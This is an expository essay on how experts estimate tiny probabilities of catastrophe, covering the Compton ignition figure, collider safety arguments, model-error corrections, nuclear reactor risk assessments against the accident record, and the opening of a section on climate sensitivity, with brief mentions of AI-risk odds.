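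The figure of three in a million comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a newspaper supplement in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and says nobody could derive it from LA-602. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

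Compton may never have given Buck the number. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, since he never corrected Buck. In either case, the number seems authoritative because it sounds like the result of a calculation, but nobody can produce that calculation. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of a superintelligent system. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports his proposal and gives Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

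Bethe rejected the idea of giving odds. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to a 1975 magazine article that repeated Buck's story.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three ways the collisions might destroy the Earth in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. One was that a collision might create a black hole, but they calculated that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak. Another was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would then spread at the speed of light.

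The reviewers gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, particles not found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the planet. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to make such lumps, and they would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

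They also had evidence that didn't depend on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10<sup>47</sup> such collisions between iron nuclei have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has changed the state of empty space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup> on the chance of triggering such a change. For gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

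The limits for strangelets are much weaker. The Moon has survived some 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei, but to apply this to RHIC, physicists have to make assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they survive being slowed down in rock. Kent lists limits for the review's three sets of assumptions, which range from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's ten years, a 500,000-fold difference. Kent adds that at these levels of risk the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. If physicists ruled out only risks that gave the Moon less than a 5% chance, each limit would be about three times higher.

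Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the Moon argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might be moving at nearly the speed of light and break apart before it stopped. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so they might produce slow strangelets that survive. Dar and his colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually make some of the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per thousand years in each galaxy, which limits the risk from RHIC to 2 in a billion per year.

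This argument has a gap too. Jaffe and colleagues report that strangelets lasting more than about a ten-millionth of a second could do damage on Earth yet decay before reaching a star. They add that finding such a gap doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They preferred to base their case on theory.

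### How small is small enough?

Kent mainly criticised what the physicists said these limits proved. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but if the true risk equalled their limit, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, but by then, according to him, the government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original version.

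Kent restated the limits as expected deaths. The star argument limits the risk to 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. The weakest Moon limit allows 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

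The multiplication is reasonable if 120 is read as the most that the star argument allows, not as a forecast. Kent stresses that the evidence is consistent with a risk of exactly zero. But physicists who say that a limit is reassuring by itself should be willing to accept a risk equal to that limit.

Kent also asked what level of risk would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste called for reducing the chance of killing a handful of people to less than about one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole population, this standard would require a risk of catastrophe far below 10<sup>-15</sup> per year, or 10<sup>-22</sup> if future generations count, though Kent admits that the second figure is controversial. It is hard to imagine an argument about strangelets reliable enough to show that the risk meets either limit. In his companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet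 production at RHIC*, he notes that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before RHIC opened, the physicist Frank Wilczek, one of the reviewers, gave theoretical reasons why accelerators couldn't make black holes. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might create tiny black holes. The extra dimensions were speculative, so Wilczek's conclusion may still have been right, but his argument was less secure than it had seemed.

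Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built a case in layers, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

- Black holes this small should decay almost instantly, both because of the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted and because of more general principles of quantum mechanics.
- If they didn't decay, most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped them, yet both are still here. To escape this argument, black holes would have to lose their charge without decaying, although both processes rest on similar quantum principles.
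- If they were stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense dead stars, that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old.

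The two ranges in the last layer overlap, so moderate errors in either calculation would not leave a gap between them. However, the work doesn't automatically apply to other machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov did a new analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that the argument behind such a small number has a far greater chance than 10<sup>-40</sup> of being wrong.

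### A correction for model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. But everyone else needs to know P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe.

A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, and these cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

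P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

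Bethe in effect set P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the calculation is sound, to zero when he called atmospheric ignition "simply impossible." P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, can still be above zero because the calculation may contain a mistake.

Errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. The formula still allows for some very small probabilities. People run lotteries successfully with odds of many millions to one because they understand the mechanism and have tested it many times.

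### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues first use retractions to estimate how often papers are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

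"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but left one form of lithium out of their model of the explosion. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fault trees used in reactor risk assessments can be incomplete in the same way. Calculations can also contain errors. The argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk the argument was meant to rule out.

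Castle Bravo is the most relevant of these cases, since it involved experts in nuclear physics who knew that the stakes were high. The medical figures are a poor reference class for a safety report that many physicists have searched for errors. Most errors also don't change the conclusion. Kent's paper misstated one of the Moon limits by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015, but the mistake didn't affect his argument.

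RHIC provides a more serious example. In 2005, after it had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they got an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the limit of 2 in a billion from exploding stars. The reassuring conclusion held even though the argument was flawed, which suggests that an estimate of how often arguments fail is not enough to judge the risk.

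### The term nobody knows

The formula also requires P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what it is. The table varies only this term, keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
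|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Critics can fairly call the corrected figure of one in a million a guess. Quoting it as the risk from a collider would again be false precision, with the made-up number moved to where it is harder to notice.

Ord and colleagues reply that the formula can show what someone must believe in order to go ahead. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

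Giddings and Mangano's paper already supplies much of that argument. If the theory of black hole decay is wrong, the charge argument and the evidence from white dwarfs still imply that the Earth is safe. Three independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, would all fail only one time in a billion. But the real arguments may not be independent. If all three shared an assumption with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, that assumption would be by far the most likely cause of a joint failure. Even then, most ways for physics to be wrong don't involve the destruction of the planet. It therefore seems reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe given a flaw well below 0.15%, though nobody could justify a figure like 10<sup>-40</sup>.

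*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger launch, points out that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. When the calculated risk is large, a small chance of a flaw in the calculation makes little difference. If the calculated risk is 10% and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, allowing for the flaw changes the risk by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. But nobody could claim such reliability for a step-by-step estimate of AI risk. If the chance of a flaw were one half, the overall risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

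## Nuclear reactor risk calculations and the accidents that followed

No collider has damaged the Earth, but that record fits a risk of one in a million as well as a risk of zero, so it is a poor test of the physicists' calculations. The operating record of nuclear reactors is a stronger test of reactor risk calculations. Engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown before one had happened at a commercial plant in the United States. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for more than 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and several had melted down.

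Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel in the core overheats and can melt. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, per reactor per year.

### Early estimates

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted an estimate of the probability of a major reactor accident since the 1950s. A 1957 study described an accident that could kill 3,400 people. Experts polled at the time put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, though the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

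*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's attempts in the 1960s to better estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. One contractor, working from limited operating data, estimated that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data and diagrams of reactor systems, put the probability between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup>. The first figure was between 200,000 and 20 trillion times the second. AEC staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC published neither.

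General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this figure "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

In 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a much larger study. Rasmussen warned that the result would have "a significant lack of precision". Hanauer wondered whether they should attempt the study before they really knew how.

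### Event trees and fault trees

The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work while the study was under way. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant, and it relied on two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a pipe springs a small leak once in 100 reactor-years. Emergency cooling should then start, but it fails 1 time in 1,000. If it fails, the operators try to restore cooling by hand, and they fail 1 time in 10. The tree has three endings:

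| What happens after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.01 × 0.999 | about 1 in 100 |
| Emergency cooling fails, operators restore it | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.9 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Emergency cooling fails, operators do not restore it | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and it is how an analyst would get the figure of 1 in 1,000 for emergency cooling. Suppose the system has two pumps, each of which fails 3% of the time, and that both draw water through a single valve, which sticks 1 time in 10,000. Cooling fails if the first pump *and* the second pump fail, *or* if the valve sticks. Probabilities joined by "and" multiply, provided the failures are independent, and small probabilities joined by "or" roughly add up:

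0.03 × 0.03 + 0.0001 = 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001

The method is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to have seen a meltdown, or even a complete failure of emergency cooling. Pumps and valves fail often enough that engineers can measure their failure rates and use the trees to calculate the probability of a much rarer event.

Rasmussen's team did this for a large number of accident sequences and added up the results. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) reports the total as about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

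The study gave an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction for the probabilities in its accident curves. If the same factor applies to core melts, their estimated probability ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

Most readers saw neither the fault trees nor the uncertainty range. The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers, putting a person's yearly chance of death at 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The reactor figure counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

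The study also called it significant that reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was much too short to support the estimate. If the contractor's 1960s figure of 1 in 500 had been right, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown would still have been 67%. At the usual 95% level, the record ruled out only risks above about 1 in 67, which is 300 times the study's figure, so support for the lower figure had to come from the study's fault and event trees.

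### How one cause can defeat every backup

The weak point in the pump calculation is multiplying the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the second pump is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. But the same technician may have serviced both pumps badly, or both may stand in a room that floods. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that also disables the other. The chance that both fail is then 0.003 from the shared cause plus 0.027 × 0.027 from separate causes, or about 0.0037. This is about four times the original 0.0009, although each pump is as reliable as before.

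The more backups a plant has, the more a calculation that assumes independent failures understates its risk. If pump failures were independent, a third identical pump would cut the chance of losing all the pumps from 0.0009 to 0.000027, or 33-fold. Because the shared cause would disable the third pump too, adding it cuts the chance only from 0.0037 to 0.0030.

Raju (2014) gives an early example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. In 1966 General Electric reported a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophic failure, on the grounds that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. The figure is the product of the three annual probabilities (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

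Raju's main illustration is the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. Suppose each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be:

13 × 0.1<sup>12</sup> × 0.9 ≈ 10<sup>-11</sup>

Suppose each of a plant's 13 emergency generators has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that exactly 12 fail is then 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 1 in 85 billion. The calculation multiplies by 13 because any of the generators could be the one that keeps working. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 generators at Fukushima Daiichi at once. If a wave that high reaches the site once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of losing the generators is at least 1 in 1,000 per year, however reliable each one is.

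Even in 1975, a competent analyst would not have done the Fukushima calculation in quite this way. The NRC lists an appendix of the Reactor Safety Study devoted to failures with a common cause. But an analyst can include only the shared causes that somebody has thought of, and there is rarely enough data to estimate how often they occur.

### The Lewis review

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study and especially its executive summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers called the study a conscientious and honest effort but could not determine whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low.

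The reviewers found errors in both directions and had no way to tell which were larger. The study had probably underestimated common-cause failures, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as it claimed. But it had often used cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do, and had given no credit for improvisation by operators, which had saved the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975.

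They were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, nobody had managed to quantify failures with a common cause, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The report was also so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check it.

Despite all this, the reviewers called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The trees show which combinations of failures lead to a meltdown and roughly which matter most, and an engineer can act on that without knowing the overall probability of a meltdown. Where data were lacking, the reviewers wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to put numbers on what they could not quantify.

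One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

NRC largely accepted the review. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff who compared reactors with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty and, as von Hippel had argued, the difficulty of being confident in estimates far below what experience supports.

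The nuclear industry thought the reviewers had criticized the estimate too harshly. EPRI, the electricity companies' research institute, published a rival analysis. EPRI agreed with the review on most issues, and even concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. But it argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and could be too low by a factor of 4 at most.

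This was a bold claim about a number with such wide error bars, and it looks worse in hindsight. US reactors of the kind the study covered have since accumulated thousands of reactor-years of operation, with one core-damage accident. If the risk had been 12 times lower than the study estimated, the chance of at least one such accident in the first 3,840 reactor-years would have been under 3%.

### Three Mile Island

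That accident happened on 28 March 1979, about two months after the policy statement. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

Before the Reactor Safety Study, engineers worried mainly about a large pipe breaking, and regulators required plants to withstand this. The study found that small leaks could matter more because they were more frequent, and that human error was a major contributor to risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these findings enough weight.

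The accident revived support for the method. *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's short history for the NRC, reports that the commissions investigating the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing, new designs and research priorities.

Three Mile Island is good evidence for the study's ranking of dangers but very weak evidence about the total risk, since one accident by 1979 could easily have been bad luck. The ranking held up partly because it was broad. The study had named small leaks and operator error as important kinds of failure, but had not forecast the specific valve failure and operator errors that occurred.

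### Testing 1 in 20,000 against the record

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Two occurred at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), three at Fukushima (units 1, 2 and 3), and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). This is one accident in about 1,900 reactor-years, ten times the rate estimated in the 1975 study.

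Could the study have been right and the world unlucky? At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 15,247 / 20,000, or about 0.76. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *n* accidents when the expected number is *λ*:

P(*n*) = e<sup>-*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

For *λ* = 0.76, the chance is about 47% for no accidents, 36% for one and 14% for two, leaving about 4% for three or more. The table gives the chance of at least three, six or eight accidents at the study's central figure and at the top of its range, where the expected number is 3.8.

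| Accidents | If the risk is 1 in 20,000 | If the risk is 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 4% | 73% |
| 6 or more | 0.014% | 19% |
| 8 or more | 1 in 700,000 | 4% |

The central figure is poor on all of these counts, but the top of the range is reasonably good on two. Someone in 1975 who had planned for a risk of 1 in 4,000 would not have been much surprised by what followed. The range was therefore more useful than the central figure, even though the Lewis review found it too narrow.

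The three rows use different ways of counting accidents, and the choice greatly affects the result. The last row treats the Fukushima meltdowns as three separate accidents. Raju defends this because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. That is correct for calculating the average meltdown rate, but the Poisson formula assumes that the accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three. Treating them as a coincidence repeats the mistake of multiplying the failure rates of 13 generators. The figure of 1 in 700,000 therefore greatly overstates the case against the study. Counting Fukushima once leaves six accidents and a chance of 0.014%.

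It is also unclear what should count as an accident. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted 50 kilograms of fuel, whereas the reactors in the 1975 study held about 100 tons each. Rose and Sweeting leave out both Saint-Laurent accidents and Greifswald, but include a 1967 accident at a British power reactor that Raju omits. They count four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,700, with a 95% interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are on both lists. If we count just those three, the chance of that many accidents under the study's central figure is the 4% in the first row, which casts doubt on that figure but doesn't refute it.

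Another objection is that most of these reactors were not the kind the study examined, which was American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s. The Saint-Laurent reactors were cooled by gas, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core that no American power company used. The fairest test uses only American light-water reactors, which had one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The study's figure implies an expected 0.19 accidents in that time and a 17% chance of at least one, so on this test the study could well have been right.

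The record is fairly strong evidence that the world's reactors as a group were more dangerous than the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 implied, probably by a factor of 4 to 10. It does not show that the study was wrong about the reactors it described. But people applied the figure more widely, and the executive summary encouraged them to see it as the risk of nuclear power in general.

*WASH-1400* (1981), a *Nuclear Technology* paper defending the study on the industry's behalf, compared it with operating experience and concluded that its central estimate could be too low by at most a factor of 4. For the world's reactors, that limit holds if we count three accidents, but not if we count six or eight.

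### Newer designs and smaller numbers

Raju focused mainly on the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer reactors. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR design at 7.08 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per reactor-year, and Westinghouse put that of its AP1000 at 5.09 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Officials at India's state nuclear company gave 10<sup>-7</sup> for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission called the chance of an accident in the country "1-in-infinity".

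Areva's and Westinghouse's figures each have at least one digit too many, and probably two. Rounding 7.08 to 7 would lose no useful information, but it would not help answer the larger question of whether the risk is anywhere near one in a million.

Raju uses the accident record to calculate the probability that the true accident frequency is as low as each company says. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability for Kudankulam is 4 × 10<sup>-24</sup>. Raju rightly warns readers not to take such values literally. The chance that the model doesn't apply to Kudankulam is far greater than 10<sup>-24</sup>. Ord and colleagues made the same objection to tiny probabilities in collider safety reports.

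There is good reason to think that Raju's calculation doesn't apply to the new designs, because it assumes that all reactors share one accident rate. It therefore shows only that the reactors that have run so far were less safe than the new designs are supposed to be, which the manufacturers could accept. Raju also tries a version in which safety improves as the industry gains experience, and the probability for the EPR is still only about 10<sup>-11</sup> with Fukushima counted once. But this version assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The accident rate claimed for the EPR is about 700 times lower than the average in Raju's record, so the assumption largely determines the result.

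A better argument against the manufacturers is that there is too little operating experience to support their figures. A thousand EPRs would have to run without core damage for more than 4,000 years before the record alone could confirm a rate of 7 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per reactor-year at the 95% level. Other industries have also found that such figures can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated that the batteries in its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but Raju notes that it happened twice in 52,000 hours.

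Raju also looks at how the manufacturers behave. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident is 10<sup>-7</sup> per year, fair insurance for the full sum would cost 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, or about $40 at the time. Yet foreign suppliers refused to build in India unless the law protected them from liability. Raju concludes that they don't believe their own numbers. They may have feared that a court or a later government would ignore the cap, but even an unlimited bill would be cheap to insure at 10<sup>-7</sup>, so at the very least they didn't trust insurers to believe the numbers.

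### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, several researchers published accident rates based on the worldwide record, and critics asked why the NRC still relied on PRA. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) answered for the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. The worldwide estimates they list range from about 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year.

Their main reply is that such averages treat all reactors as interchangeable. Risk depends on details such as how many generators a plant has and where it keeps them, and the risk estimates in recent PRAs of American plants differ by more than a factor of 10. Plants have also changed in response to accidents and to PRAs themselves. An inspector in Ohio can't use an average that includes Chernobyl to decide what to fix at a particular plant.

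The argument about lessons learned is right but limited. When engineers fix the cause of the last accident, they make that accident less likely, but the total risk still depends on causes that nobody has fixed yet. Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and Chernobyl with a botched test, and fixing those causes did nothing to prevent Fukushima, which began with a tsunami.

Siu and colleagues also say that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a gambler's knowledge that seven is the most likely total from two dice, which a roll of twelve would not refute. The comparison is fair for a single accident, but a gambler who kept rolling twelves would eventually suspect the dice, and a few thousand reactor-years are a reasonable number of trials. The same report also gives what most people would call a prediction, a chance of about 5% that a core-damage accident will happen somewhere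 in the United States over ten years if nothing changes.

The report concedes that a large gap between PRA results and the worldwide record is a good reason to re-examine the models. Current estimates for American plants average about 1 in 20,000, coincidentally the same as in 1975. Using the one American accident, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. That range includes the PRA average, but it is wide enough to include almost any figure seriously proposed for these plants.

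The evidence for component failure rates is better than the evidence for total risk estimates. Pumps and valves fail often, and NRC has found that the failure rates in its PRAs generally agree with experience in operating plants. Tests of whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with the PRA estimates for four of the five types NRC compared. If the total risk estimates are wrong, the most likely reason is that the fault and event trees leave something out or combine the component failures incorrectly.

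Analysts have found large omissions in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). The 1975 study covered fires only briefly, even after the Browns Ferry fire, and detailed fire models arrived in the early 1980s. Around 1990, a French study showed that under some conditions a reactor can be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down as while running at full power. Most earlier PRAs had covered only full power. Each discovery improved PRAs, but also showed that the error bars on earlier totals hadn't accounted for what was missing.

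When the NRC followed up the 1975 study with a larger one, it presented core damage frequency as a probability distribution, because nobody can calculate the value with certainty. In probabilistic risk assessments from the 1980s, the top of the range is typically ten or more times the bottom. Siu and colleagues explain that these ranges usually reflect uncertainty about inputs such as pump failure rates, but not the chance that the model is wrong or has missed something. They advise readers to remember this when a result has several significant digits.

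Like the 1979 policy, the report treats differences between risk estimates as more reliable than the totals. If engineers leave out a hazard such as a tsunami when they calculate a plant's risk before and after a proposed change, the omission affects both totals equally and cancels out when they subtract one from the other.

But errors don't cancel in a comparison when the missing cause affects one option more than the other. Suppose the plant with two pumps can add either a third identical pump or one of a different design in a different building. A calculation that assumes the pumps fail independently rates the options as equally good, since either reduces the chance of losing every pump to about 1 in 37,000. Once the shared cause is included, the chance is about 1 in 330 with the identical pump and about 1 in 9,000 with the different one.

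### Why are Japanese figures so low?

Since the Fukushima accident, Japanese power companies have had to publish probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for the reactors they restart. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 of these reactors with 26 American ones of the same general type and generation. It covers only accidents that start inside the plant while it is running, which excludes those caused by earthquakes and tsunamis. The estimated risk per reactor-year averaged about 1 in 400,000 for the Japanese reactors and about 1 in 42,000 for the American ones. Some of the Japanese reactors were designed decades ago but had estimates as low as those for the newest American designs.

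Narukawa and colleagues found only a partial physical explanation for the low Japanese figures. Japanese plants have added emergency equipment since 2011, but in an earlier assessment the largest addition reduced risk only about twofold. Automatic switching of the cooling supply and extra relief valves help some Japanese reactors, but some American ones have them too. The Japanese PRAs also appear to use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by up to a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not calculate how much each factor contributes, and they don't rule out real differences in maintenance. They conclude that the low figures reflect the data and assumptions behind them and are not a direct measure of safety.

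Operating experience won't soon show whether these estimates are accurate. Over 10,000 reactor-years, the Japanese average implies 0.025 accidents of this kind and the American average 0.24, so the most likely result either way is none. The only practical way to check the estimates is to examine their inputs.

Another reason to doubt the Japanese estimates is that, for many of the plants, the recent figures are higher than those from 2004, even though the companies have added safety equipment since then. Extra equipment should have lowered the risk, so the earlier figures were probably too low. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, has described a "10<sup>-6</sup> culture" in Japan, and Narukawa and colleagues think the increase fits that description. They warn that a company with a very low figure may use it to justify leaving a plant as it is.

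## Expert judgement of climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Unlike nuclear accidents, which regulators can count, this warming cannot yet be observed in full. The amount of carbon dioxide has not doubled since pre-industrial times, and even if it had, the oceans would take centuries to finish warming. For most of the four decades after 1979, the accepted estimate was 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that nine scientists had reached largely by judgement.

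### Two models and a margin

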